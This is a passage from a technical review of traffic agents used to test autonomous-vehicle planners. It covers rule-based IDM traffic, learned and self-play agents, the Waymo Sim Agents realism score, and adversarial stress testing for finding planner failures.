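That omission matters when a planner forces its way into traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out at 6 m/s, only 5 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. If the other driver takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 1 m before braking begins. If the driver then brakes at 4 m/s², the car hits the ego vehicle at a relative speed of 2.8 m/s.

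The IDM has no reaction time. With the earlier parameters and b = 2 m/s², its formula gives 38 m/s² of braking, more than any real car could deliver. Unless the simulator caps the braking, the follower slows from 10 to 6.2 m/s in one 0.1 s tick. There is no collision, and the planner loses no points for the danger it caused. A developer who used this score to choose between planners could prefer the one that pushes in, because it makes more progress.

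The opposite distortion arises because an IDM agent considers only its own path. Suppose two lanes merge, and the ego vehicle is driving at a steady 4 m/s in one of them. A car in the other lane is travelling at 6 m/s, with its front bumper 6 m behind the ego vehicle's rear. A human driver would slow down and merge behind the ego vehicle. The IDM car has nothing ahead in its own lane, so it accelerates, and when the lanes meet three seconds later it is alongside the ego vehicle. The formula then calls for extreme braking, but braking can't separate two cars that already overlap, so they collide even though the planner did nothing wrong.

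nuPlan's lengthened outlines should help at a merge like this one. They do less for a lane change, because a car in a parallel lane extends mostly along its own lane until it turns towards the next. Hagedorn and colleagues report that IDM agents ignore attempts to change lanes and then brake too hard if the other car moves over anyway. The worst case they describe is an IDM planner in IDM traffic, where neither side takes account of the adjacent lane and cars seem to appear from nowhere.

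Such collisions are weak evidence about the planner. Kesting and colleagues point out that models of this kind assume drivers avoid collisions, and that any collisions that still occur in simulation have no explanatory or predictive power. They were writing about traffic made up entirely of modelled drivers. A planner tested among IDM agents can still cause a meaningful collision, but someone has to check whether the agent could have anticipated it.

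### How PDM-Closed came to lead nuPlan

The IDM can also drive the ego vehicle. nuPlan includes a planner that finds a route along lane centrelines and sets its speed by the formula, and it outscored the learned planners in closed-loop tests. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, extended it into PDM-Closed, which plans as follows:

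1. It finds a centreline that leads to the destination.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
3. It uses the IDM to generate 15 candidate paths, with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, and three positions: on the centreline, 1 m to the left and 1 m to the right.
4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate, including the errors that nuPlan's controller would make in following it.
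5. It scores the results with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own score, and picks the best.
6. If even the best candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop instead.

Dauner and colleagues entered a variant of PDM-Closed in the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which also rewarded planners for predicting the human driver's path over eight seconds. PDM-Closed predicts that path poorly, so they added a neural network that adjusts the planned path only beyond the first two seconds. nuPlan's controller uses only those two seconds, so the adjustments improve the prediction without changing how the car drives. The variant came first among 25 teams. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, PDM-Closed led nuPlan's benchmarks for years.

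The obvious suspicion is that a planner built on the IDM does well because the traffic follows the IDM too. *Towards learning-based planning* itself warns that the shared assumptions may give nuPlan's plain IDM planner an "unfair advantage". Replayed traffic offers a way to check, because an advantage that depends on IDM traffic should disappear when the other vehicles replay their recordings. Dauner and colleagues give both scores on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes:

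| What drives the ego vehicle | IDM traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 |
| Plain IDM planner | 77 | 76 |
| PlanCNN, the best purely learned planner tested | 72 | 73 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 80 | 94 |

PDM-Closed does slightly better without IDM traffic, and it leads PlanCNN by 20 points with or without it. The last row shows that the two kinds of traffic differ. The recorded human path fits the recorded traffic, but it can't adjust when IDM cars are in different places. Hagedorn and colleagues report an average distance of 9.6 m between IDM agents and the recorded vehicles over eight seconds.

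The averages may hide a small advantage for the plain IDM planner. In *Towards learning-based planning*, the planner's score in scenes where the ego vehicle follows another car rises from 77 with replayed traffic to 91 with IDM traffic, while UrbanDriver, a learned planner, gains only 5 points. In lane-change scenes, the same switch lowers the IDM planner's score from 61 to 59.

PDM-Closed has little opportunity to exploit passive followers. It never changes lanes, and since it predicts that other cars will keep their speed, it can't plan on them making room. It may still benefit from them, because cars that stay on their centrelines are easy to predict. But when Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM agents with learned ones, its score fell by only four points.

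A better explanation for the planner's lead is that it optimises the score directly. It simulates 15 candidates in a copy of nuPlan's simulation, scores them much as nuPlan will, and drives the winner. That advantage is the same whatever controls the traffic, so comparing IDM with replay can't reveal it. When Dauner and colleagues tested the other components, the score with IDM traffic fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways offsets, to 88 without the choice of speeds and to 86 without the predictions. They didn't test a version with a different scoring function, which would show how much of the lead comes from using one so close to nuPlan's.

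### Reasons to use rule-based traffic

Rule-based traffic takes little compute. In 2000, Treiber and colleagues could simulate about 100,000 vehicles in real time on an ordinary workstation. A tick is typically 0.1 to 0.2 s, and nuPlan's is 0.1 s. The formula remains roughly stable for ticks up to half the time gap T. For a driver with T = 1.5 s, that limit is about 0.75 s, so the one-second tick of the Bristol experiments would be too long.

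The IDM is also easy to inspect. If an IDM car brakes hard, the tester can see from the formula whether the gap or the closing speed caused it. The formula has no random terms, so a repeated run gives the same traffic as long as the planner and the simulator are also deterministic. A tester who wants variety can draw each driver's parameters at random, for example within 20% of the values for a normal driver, as Kesting and colleagues suggest.

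The parameters correspond to quantities researchers can measure on real roads, such as the time gap between cars. The model also reproduces some features of real traffic that nobody programmed into it. When IDM cars are packed closely enough on a circular road, stop-and-go waves form and travel backwards at about 15 km/h, as they do on motorways.

Because the rule is explicit, a tester can also correct some of its faults. For example, capping the follower's braking at 4 m/s² and delaying its reaction by a second would turn the forced merge at 6 m/s into a collision. The tester would have to change nuPlan's scoring too, because it doesn't penalize the planner for being hit from behind once the lane change is complete.

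## Agents learned from recordings and from self-play

An IDM car won't make room for a driver who is about to merge. Instead of writing more rules for such cases, developers can train a policy to imitate recorded drivers, or train it by self-play, in which copies of the policy drive among each other and improve by trial and error. Agents trained by imitation tend to move like people but make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Agents trained by self-play seldom crash into each other, but they may drive in ways that no person would.

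### Imitating recorded drivers

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning. The developer collects N recorded situations sᵢ, each with the action aᵢ that the human took, and adjusts the policy's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(πθ(sᵢ), aᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the policy's choice is from the human's. Rahmani and colleagues give squared error as the typical choice for continuous actions such as steering. This can go badly wrong when people disagree. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy with the smallest squared error drives straight into it. A policy that chooses from a list of actions can give each side a probability of 50% instead.

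SMART works from such a list, made up of its half-second pieces of motion, which are called tokens. At each step, the network gives every token a probability for each agent, and the simulator draws one token per agent and moves them all. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, write the probability of a whole simulated future as a product over these steps,

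P(a¹, …, aᵀ | C₀, M) = ∏ P(aᵗ⁺¹ | Cₜ, M),

where M is the map, Cₜ the state of the scene after step t, and aᵗ⁺¹ the set of tokens that the agents carry out next. An eight-second future takes 16 steps.

Within each step, the agents choose independently. If two cars reach a junction together and each has a 50% chance of going, both go in a quarter of the runs, and neither can respond to the other until the next token, half a second later. If each token covered less time, the cars could respond sooner, but the simulation would need more steps.

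Diffusion models generate whole paths for all the agents together. As in nuPlan-R, they start from random noise and remove it step by step. The network learns this by estimating the noise added to recorded paths. Since it processes all the paths at once, it can determine which of two cars goes first before either moves. But it has to run many times to produce one set of paths, and the simulator needs a new set whenever the planner departs from the path the model predicted for the ego vehicle.

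*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) reduces the computation a diffusion model needs by describing each path as a polynomial. A six-second path with ten positions a second takes 120 numbers, but a fifth-degree polynomial for each of the two directions takes only 12. The polynomial path also can't jitter from one time step to the next. Yao reports smoother and more plausible traffic than conventional models produce.

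### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning trains a policy only on situations that human drivers got into. In a closed loop, a small mistake therefore leads to a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next mistake is likely to be larger.

How far a simulated car drifts off course depends on whether its policy has learned to recover from small errors. Suppose the policy moves the car 5 cm towards the kerb with every token. If nothing else happens, the car is 0.8 m off course after 16 tokens. If each token also increases the existing error by 20%, because the policy was rarely trained on cars in that position, the car ends up 4.4 m off course and has left its lane. If the policy instead corrects 20% of the existing error with each token, the car is never more than 25 cm off course.

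CAT-K, short for "closest among top K", fine-tunes a model such as SMART to recover when it drifts from the recorded path. The model drives through a recorded scene. At each step, the program takes the model's K most probable tokens and carries out the one that ends nearest to the recorded path. It then trains the model to choose the token that leads back towards that path from the car's current position. If the program drew tokens at random, the car might turn left where the human went straight on, and steering back to the recorded path would no longer make sense.

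How much CAT-K fine-tuning helps depends on the set-up. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced SMART's collision rate from 17% to 6% and its off-road rate from 13% to 9%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the collision rate fell only from 5.5% to 4.7%, and the off-road rate stayed at 12.5%. Chang and colleagues ran the models at five decisions a second instead of the usual two. Over eight seconds, errors could therefore build up across 40 decisions rather than 16, which may explain part of the difference.

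Fine-tuning can't make up for recordings that leave out the reason for an action. A recording contains only what one vehicle's sensors could detect. If a car ahead brakes for an obstacle hidden from those sensors, it appears in the data to brake for no reason, and as Wang and colleagues point out, a model may learn to do the same. When missing data causes a simulated car to stop on an empty road during a planner test, the error looks like an important rare event.

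Wang and colleagues address this by training a second network that gives each candidate token a score R between 0 and 1, according to whether the resulting scene looks reasonable. The simulator multiplies each token's probability by exp(βR), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives an unexplained stop a probability of 60% and continuing to drive a probability of 40%. If their scores are 0.1 and 0.9 and β is 2, the probability of the stop falls to 23%. The method reduced collisions by 31.2% and traffic violations by 33.2% without retraining the traffic model. But the second network was trained on rules about safety, traffic law and feasible motion, so it also suppresses mistakes that real drivers make. A tester who wants to know how a planner responds when somebody runs a red light may prefer to leave this network out.

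### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The usual measure of realism in simulated traffic comes from a public competition. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, entrants receive a map and one second of recorded movement, and must simulate 32 possible eight-second futures for every car, pedestrian and cyclist in the scene. The real scene had only one future, so the score measures how probable that future is, given the 32 simulated ones.

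The score doesn't compare positions directly. It uses ten features in three groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Kinematic | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration |
| Interaction | Collision, distance to the nearest object, time to collision |
| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road edge, running a red light |

For each feature, the scoring program builds a histogram from the simulated futures and looks up the recorded values in it. If a fifth of the simulated speeds fall in the same bin as the recorded speed, the recorded speed has a likelihood of 0.2. An agent's score for a feature is

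m = exp((1/N) Σ log p(F(xₜ))),

where F(xₜ) is the recorded value at time t, p its likelihood and N the number of valid time steps. Collisions count once per future. If the recorded car didn't collide and the simulated one did in 2 of its 32 futures, the likelihood is about 30/32, or 0.94. A weighted mean of all the features gives the overall realism score.

The best published scores are almost identical. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports the highest score and compares it with that of *RLFTSim* (2026), which fine-tunes traffic agents by reinforcement learning. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives the 2025 leaderboard scores of SMART-R1 and VBD, and the score of its own model, CNeVA.

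| Traffic model | How it was trained | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | Imitation only | 0.7865 |
| RLFTSim | Reinforcement learning after imitation | 0.7857 |
| SMART-R1 | Reinforcement learning after imitation | 0.7855 |
| VBD | Imitation, with a diffusion model | 0.7200 |
| CNeVA | Adjustable behaviour, no closed-loop fine-tuning | 0.7145 |

The top three models score within 0.001 of each other. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse scored two extreme cases for comparison, using scenes without recorded collisions. Copying the real future 32 times scored 0.82, and a random policy scored 0.454. The leading models are therefore close to the ceiling, although the ceiling varies from one set of scenes to another.

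A higher realism score doesn't always mean better driving. Cornelisse found that collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score, and that the recordings contain many false ones. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% went off the road, nearly always because of labelling errors. A simulated driver that copied every recorded path but never crashed or left the road scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. *RLFTSim* uses the realism score itself as the reward, so its training may reinforce such errors.

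The score also does not account for when things happen. Cornelisse traced the calculation in the code and found that it pools all the time steps, although Waymo's description suggests a separate histogram for each one. An agent that brakes equally hard but two seconds too late can therefore get the same score for acceleration, even though that delay can determine whether there is a collision in a planner test.

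### Responding to a planner that nobody recorded

A traffic model for testing has to respond properly to whatever the planner does, including things that human drivers rarely do. The challenge barely tests this, because no unusual planner takes part. Entrants simulate the ego vehicle along with the traffic, and Waymo judges the ego vehicle by how well it imitates the recording. The rules do require the traffic to be separable from the ego vehicle, so a tester could in principle swap in a new planner.

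Suppose that in nearly all the recordings in which a driver brakes behind another car, there is also a red light ahead. A model could learn to brake for the car or for the light, and either rule would predict the recorded braking equally well. If the planner being tested mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and stops at a green light, a follower that learned to brake for cars will stop too, but one that learned to brake for lights will drive into the ego vehicle. The realism score doesn't distinguish between these models because it measures how traffic behaves around an ego vehicle that drives like a person, while the tester needs to know how traffic behaves around this planner.

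*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* offers some indirect evidence of this problem. When SMART drove the ego vehicle, its collision rate was markedly higher among cautious agents and IDM cars, which suggests that it had not learned to deal with drivers who give way more than usual. The test put SMART in the planner's position, but SMART would use the same network to drive background cars.

A policy can also be more realistic than another but drive less safely. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested several policies by letting each drive one car among replayed traffic. A fine-tuned version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. A policy trained mainly by self-play scored 0.725 and caused collisions in 0.7%.

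### Learning by self-play

In self-play, every car in the scene runs the same policy, and each chooses its actions from its own observations. At first they all drive at random. As the policy improves, the other cars each car meets improve too, so the task gets harder without anyone designing harder scenes. In the simplest version, a car gets a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road.

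Self-play takes a great deal of simulated driving. Cornelisse and colleagues report that an earlier simulator ran at 2,000 steps a second, so a billion steps would take nearly six days. GPUDrive runs many scenes in parallel on a graphics processor, and its developers claim a million frames a second. It takes its maps, starting positions and destinations from the Waymo recordings, which makes the scenes realistic, although the agents' driving may not be.

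GIGAFLOW took self-play furthest. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that it trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion km. In each episode, each agent receives its own weights for the parts of the reward, such as arriving quickly or keeping clear of other cars, and the policy takes these weights as input. One network therefore learns many driving styles, and a tester can choose one by setting the weights.

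*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* made its aggressive, normal and cautious drivers this way. When each drove the ego vehicle among IDM cars, the aggressive driver collided most, as intended. The cautious driver collided slightly more often than the normal one, which suggests that hesitating in dense traffic can also cause collisions.

### Conventions that no human follows

The self-play reward doesn't depend on how people drive. If two cars meet on a narrow road, they avoid each other equally well by both keeping left or both keeping right. Copies of one policy can learn either convention, because the reward doesn't favor the side that local drivers use. Cornelisse and colleagues note that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may even learn to drive in reverse.

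Self-play also favours speed, because reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards. Cornelisse and colleagues' plain self-play policy averaged 38 steps per episode, while one they trained to stay close to human driving averaged 64. The plain policy drove through narrow gaps and swerved around other cars. If rewards are discounted by 1% per step, for instance, arriving after 38 steps is worth 30% more than arriving after 64.

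When the policy without human data drove among copies of itself, 1.0% of its cars collided. Among replayed human traffic, 2.7% collided, including 2.1% that were at fault. Some increase is natural because replayed cars can't get out of the way, but the collisions were also severe. In 23.3% of the collisions the policy caused, the change in speed exceeded 15 mph, above which serious injury becomes much more likely. The figure was 2.0% for the policy with human data.

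GIGAFLOW's developers dealt with strange behaviour by adjusting the reward, and ended up with nine separately tuned terms. That takes a lot of work, and it isn't obvious in advance which reward will make a car wait its turn.

### SPACeR: tying self-play to a model of human driving

SPACeR, Chang and colleagues' method, uses a fine-tuned SMART model as a reference for human driving. The agents still learn by self-play in GPUDrive, but their training includes two extra terms. The first is a reward for actions that the reference model considers likely:

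r = r_task + α log π_ref(a | s).

Here r_task is the ordinary self-play reward, π_ref(a | s) is the probability the reference model assigns to action a in scene s, and α is a weight. An action people take half the time adds −0.7α to the reward, and one they take 1% of the time adds −4.6α.

The second term is a penalty of β times the divergence between the agent's policy π and the reference,

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | o) log[π(a | o) / π_ref(a | s)],

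where the sum is over all the actions available and o is what the agent can observe. The reference model is given the whole scene, while the agent knows only what is within 50 m. This is easy to calculate because both models choose from the same 200 tokens, each 0.2 s long.

The log-likelihood term rewards an agent for dropping less common behaviour, and the divergence penalty corrects this. Suppose that 60% of drivers wait at a certain junction and 40% go. An agent that always waits gets an average log-likelihood of log 0.6 = −0.51, while an agent that waits 60% of the time, as people do, gets −0.67. The divergence is 0.51 for the agent that always waits and zero for the one that copies the mixture.

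The experimental results match the calculation. Adding only the likelihood reward changed realism from 0.70 to 0.69, while adding only the penalty raised it to 0.73. With the penalty in place, Chang and colleagues could also remove the reward for reaching the destination, and realism rose to 0.74. Adding the likelihood reward to that version made no difference.

They give these results for vehicles on a sample of the Waymo validation scenes:

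| Method | Realism | Scenes simulated per second |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 0.710 | 211.8 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 22.5 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 211.8 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 22.5 |

SPACeR scored higher than SMART on realism but lower than CAT-K. Its lead over SMART may not hold generally, because SMART scored 0.763 in Wang and colleagues' tests. The scores aren't strictly comparable, but SMART's two scores differ by twice SPACeR's lead.

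SPACeR is clearly faster than CAT-K. Its policy has about 65,000 parameters, against CAT-K's 3.2 million, and would simulate a million scenes in 79 minutes instead of more than 12 hours. SPACeR also reached 0.732 with a small reference model that scored only 0.636. This is presumably because the agents learn through self-play what the reference model gets wrong.

Pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths in these tests. A separate version of SPACeR that also controls them scored 0.729 on these agents, against 0.648 for plain self-play. Chang and colleagues caution that the score doesn't measure whether pedestrians keep to the pavement or use crossings.

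Cornelisse and colleagues needed much less human data. They trained a small policy by behaviour cloning on 30 minutes of recorded driving and penalised the self-play policy for diverging from the cloned one. This reduced the rate of at-fault collisions with replayed traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%. More data made little difference. But in 200 particularly difficult scenes, the rate was between 2.1% and 2.8%.

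### Do SPACeR agents judge planners better?

Chang and colleagues also used their agents to evaluate 18 policies trained by self-play (an appendix lists 22), ten planners that generate many candidate paths and choose the best-rated one, and ten IDM planners. Each planner drove through the same scenes with replayed traffic, with CAT-K agents and with SPACeR agents. They calculated NAVSIM's score for every run, then measured how closely the planners' scores in each kind of learned traffic correlated with their scores in replayed traffic.

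The correlation was lower for SPACeR than for CAT-K on every part of the score, especially for collisions. Chang and colleagues conclude that SPACeR traffic reacts more and penalises unsafe planners more realistically.

The result supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Replayed cars cause false collisions, so traffic that reacts sensibly should give different scores from replay. But traffic that swerves out of the way of every bad planner would also give different scores, and completely random scores would have the lowest correlation of all. A low correlation with a flawed test shows that the new test is different, but showing that the new test is better requires some other standard.

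The experiment included planners that could provide such a standard. One of the path-generating planners had its collision checking switched off, and some of the self-play policies were rewarded for colliding. A good test should rank these planners near the bottom. If they ranked higher with SPACeR agents because the agents avoided them, the lower correlation would reflect a worse test. Testing more planners from outside GPUDrive would also help, since the self-play planners learned in the same simulator as the SPACeR agents and use the same type of network.

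### Pedestrians trained together with the car

Self-play usually trains copies of one policy, but different kinds of agents can also learn together. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a car and 12 pedestrians at the same time, on a map with a crossroads and a T-junction. The pedestrians follow the shortest path to their destinations, and their policy decides only whether to go or wait. A pedestrian who goes may jaywalk, with a probability that depends on a personality trait hidden from the car and is at most 25%.

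For comparison, Aryan and colleagues trained a second car alone among scripted pedestrians who never wait. They then tested both cars with both kinds of pedestrians, in 500 episodes for each combination:

| Car | Pedestrians | Reached its destination | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | Scripted | 65% | 20% |
| Trained alone | Co-trained | 65% | 16% |
| Co-trained | Scripted | 76% | 16% |
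| Co-trained | Co-trained | 78% | 14% |

Aryan and colleagues' main result is that co-training reduced collisions by 30%, from 20% to 14%. They compare the first row with the last, which differ in both the car and the pedestrians.

The second row matters most to a tester. The car is the same as in the first row and reaches its destination just as often, but it collides in 16% of episodes instead of 20%. The pedestrians had learned to wait when a car approached at speed. With 500 episodes per row, the difference of four percentage points could be chance, though one would expect fewer collisions when pedestrians wait. If the difference is real, the pedestrians account for between two and four of the six points in the headline result, depending on whether one changes them before or after the car.

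The reward directly encouraged pedestrians to wait, although Aryan and colleagues describe this behaviour as emergent. Pedestrians received a small bonus for waiting near a fast car, as well as a penalty for being hit. The car received no reward for stopping, so that it wouldn't learn to give way forever. Unsurprisingly, given these incentives, the pedestrians took over some of the collision avoidance.

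The experiment did reveal a weakness in the co-trained car. Within 3 m of a pedestrian on a crossing, it averaged 5.43 m/s. Near a pedestrian who was crossing the road elsewhere, it averaged 8.08 m/s, close to its top speed of 8.33 m/s. These irregular crossings made up 13% of all crossings but accounted for 62% of the collisions.

Irregular crossings probably did not cause most of the collisions. When Aryan and colleagues removed them altogether in another experiment, the collision rate fell only from 16% to 15%. If irregular crossings had caused 62% of the collisions, the rate should have fallen to about 6%. Many of the people who were hit might also have been hit if they had used a crossing. Irregular crossings did matter when they were common, and at a rate of 50% the car collided in 28% of episodes.

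### Partners that cover for the planner

A collision usually takes two failures. The planner has to make a mistake, and the other road user has to fail to make up for it:

P(collision) = P(planner errs) × P(other agent fails to compensate).

Suppose planner A fails to give way in 10% of encounters, but the pedestrians have trained with it and get out of its way in 95% of those cases, so it collides in 0.5% of encounters. Planner B fails to give way in only 2% of encounters, but its pedestrians haven't trained with it and get out of its way in half of those cases, so it collides in 1%. Judged by collision rate, A looks twice as safe as B, although it fails to give way five times as often.

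In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, planners trained by self-play almost never caused a collision when the other agents used the policy they had trained with. Their at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars. Training for longer, up to 100 billion steps, didn't close the gap, and a more elaborate reward widened it. A developer who tested only with the training partners would see a nearly perfect planner from early in training.

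A planner can overfit to other agents even when they don't adapt to it. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only among replayed cars. These policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. In Aryan and colleagues' study, the pedestrians had also adapted to the car, and only that kind of adaptation can make an unchanged planner look safer.

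Real pedestrians step back from cars that aren't stopping, so a tester shouldn't remove every reaction. The problem is agents that learn the habits of the planner under test, which the tester can prevent by training them without that planner and then freezing their policies. The agents may still compensate for its mistakes within a run, as careful people do. The tester can find these cases by logging how often a pedestrian had to retreat or another driver had to brake hard. With such a log, planner A's failures to give way would show up in 10% of encounters, even though only one in twenty of them ended in a collision.

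## Agents that search for the planner's failures

Agents that have learned to get out of a planner's way can hide its mistakes, so developers build adversarial agents to expose them. The Q-learning pedestrian in Bristol earned points for entering the precondition zone, regardless of what the car did next. An adversarial pedestrian instead earns points when the car hits it, so training steers it towards situations that the planner being tested handles badly.

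In the simplest search, a program picks values such as the other vehicles' starting positions, runs the simulation, and repeats with new values until it detects a failure. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (Tuncali, 2019) describes a framework that works this way.

A search like this can return any crash, including one with a car that comes the wrong way round a blind bend at 100 km/h. Rahmani and colleagues describe the central challenge as balancing criticality (the scenario exposes failures) with validity (the scenario is physically plausible and could occur). Search methods differ mostly in how they enforce validity.

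### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure. Engineers used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system before *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

Let p(a) be the probability that a real pedestrian would take action a. If the actions in a run are independent, the probability of the whole run is the product of the p(a) values, and the search has to make this product as large as possible while still ending in a failure. Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, and *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) defines it like this:

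- 0 when the run reaches a failure
- log p(a) for each action before that
- −α − β × (distance from a failure) if the run ends without one

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total reward is also the most probable failure. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The adversarial policy picks an action for the pedestrian.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrian, and the planner responds.
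3. The program adds up the rewards until the run ends.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions from high-scoring runs more likely.

Suppose an ordinary step along the pavement has a probability of 0.9, a sudden step into the road 0.01, and turning back in the road 0.001. Let α be 1,000 and β be 100 per metre.

| What the pedestrian does | Result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
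| Three ordinary steps, then steps out | Collision | −4.9 |
| One ordinary step, steps out, turns back, steps out again | Collision | −16.2 |
| Four ordinary steps | The car passes 3 m away | −1,300.4 |

Before the pedestrian has learned to cause a collision, the distance term rewards it for getting closer. The large values of α and β ensure that even a very improbable collision scores higher than a miss. Once the pedestrian can cause collisions, their rewards differ only by how probable they are. The first collision in the table is 81,000 times as probable as the second, so it scores higher.

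*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* compared deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible actions. Deep reinforcement learning searched more efficiently and found failures that were more likely to occur.

However, the most probable failure is often of little use. A collision with a pedestrian who steps out one metre in front of the car requires only one unusual action, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the planner could have avoided it. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same types repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a larger and more varied set of failures. A tester could withhold the reward for collisions inside the car's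 stopping distance, or reduce it for collisions that resemble earlier ones.

### Optimising a path directly

Adaptive stress testing learns by trial and error. Another approach is to calculate how a small change to the adversary's path would affect the outcome. According to *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), a method called STRIVE introduced this kind of gradient-based search with a learned traffic prior, a model of how probable different movements are in normal traffic. A simplified version works as follows:

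1. Take a recorded scene and choose a nearby car as the adversary.
2. Describe the adversary's path by a short list of numbers z, from which the traffic model can generate the full path.
3. Simulate the scene and calculate the cost d(z) − λ log p(z), where d is the smallest distance between the two cars, p is the probability under the traffic model, and λ is a weight.
4. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the cost changes with each number in z, and adjust z slightly to reduce the cost.
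5. Repeat until the cars touch or the cost stops falling.

If an adjustment brings the adversary 0.5 m closer but makes its path ten times less probable, the first term falls by 0.5 and the second rises by 2.3λ. The search therefore makes the adjustment only if λ is below about 0.22. The adversary rams the ego vehicle if the tester sets λ much too low, and drives normally if λ is much too high.

The planner complicates step 4 because its response affects the distance between the cars, and many planners contain searches and if-statements that have no useful gradient. For these planners, the optimiser needs a smooth approximation, and the tester has to rerun the finished scenario with the real planner to see whether it still fails.

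Later methods changed parts of this procedure. KING added kinematic constraints, which rule out movements a vehicle can't make, such as sliding sideways. CAT trains the planner in a closed loop on adversarial scenes that it generates during training. *RCG* (2025) criticises CAT and another method, SEAL, for putting too much weight on closeness to a collision or on how far the ego vehicle has to deviate, which often makes the adversaries unrealistic. RCG bases its adversaries on the structure of real crashes instead.

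### Recent attempts to keep adversaries plausible

*SaFeR* (2026) limits the adversary to motions that are likely under a traffic model. Suppose the model gives a car a 60% probability of keeping its speed, 30% of braking gently, 9.9% of cutting in and 0.1% of swerving across two lanes. With a minimum probability of 1%, the search could choose the cut-in but not the swerve. SaFeR scored better on both of its realism measures than the methods it was compared with, including a gradient-based and a diffusion-based one.

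SaFeR's collision rate, however, comes from runs in which the ego vehicle replays its recorded path. A high rate shows that the adversary creates conflicts, but it isn't evidence about any planner, because a planner might have braked. *KG-ASG* (2026) raises this problem and measures attacks in a closed loop, where the planner can react. If the planner escapes, the program designs another attack using the ego vehicle's path, the type of failure and the smallest distance, for up to five rounds.

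Repeated attempts make success rates harder to compare. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of causing a crash, at least one of five attempts would cause a crash 67% of the time. A planner with that 67% rate would be no worse than one with a published rate of 20% from single attempts.

*Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, 2026) searches over the parameters of a model of how people decide to cross a road, and over the car's time of arrival. The adversarial pedestrian can therefore behave only as the model predicts some kind of pedestrian would. In closed-loop tests with a complete driving system, the simulated pedestrian accepted gaps more realistically than CARLA's rule-based one, and the car braked more smoothly.

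Another approach makes only the starting positions dangerous and lets every agent drive normally from there. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) did this with frozen, non-adversarial policies. Averaged over 12 combinations of planner and traffic, the ego vehicle succeeded in 94.72% of ordinary generated scenes and 82.86% of the critical ones, where 0.97% of runs ended in a collision that was the ego vehicle's fault. SceneControl, an older method that places agents close to the ego vehicle, caused far more collisions (9.07%) but slightly fewer that were the ego vehicle's fault (0.87%). Judged by total collisions, SceneControl would look like the better test, even though roughly nine in ten of its collisions were not the planner's fault.

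An adversary can also share a simulation with other kinds of agents. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a diffusion model controls one hand-picked adversary in nuPlan, the other vehicles follow the IDM, and pedestrians and cyclists replay their recordings. If the ego vehicle swerves to escape the adversary, an IDM car in the next lane can brake for it, but a replayed cyclist will continue along its recorded path.

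*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a rare test of such scenarios with a real vehicle. On a closed road, the researchers arranged two situations similar to ones their program had generated, and ran each 15 times. In 11 runs of the first, the vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian who emerged from behind an obstruction. In 9 runs of the second, it didn't change its path for a scooter that accelerated during its left turn. With only 15 runs of each, the true failure rates could be anywhere from about 45% to 92% for the pedestrian and 32% to 84% for the scooter. Hidden pedestrians are a standard test, so an ordinary script might have exposed the first failure without any search.

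### From a crash to a crash rate

A crash found by a search shows that the planner can fail, but not how often it would. Adaptive stress testing calculates the probability of the failure it finds, but other sequences of actions may also lead to a crash, so this is only a lower limit on the total probability of a crash. A gradient-based search doesn't sample its scenarios from known probabilities, so its results can't be corrected to estimate a failure rate.

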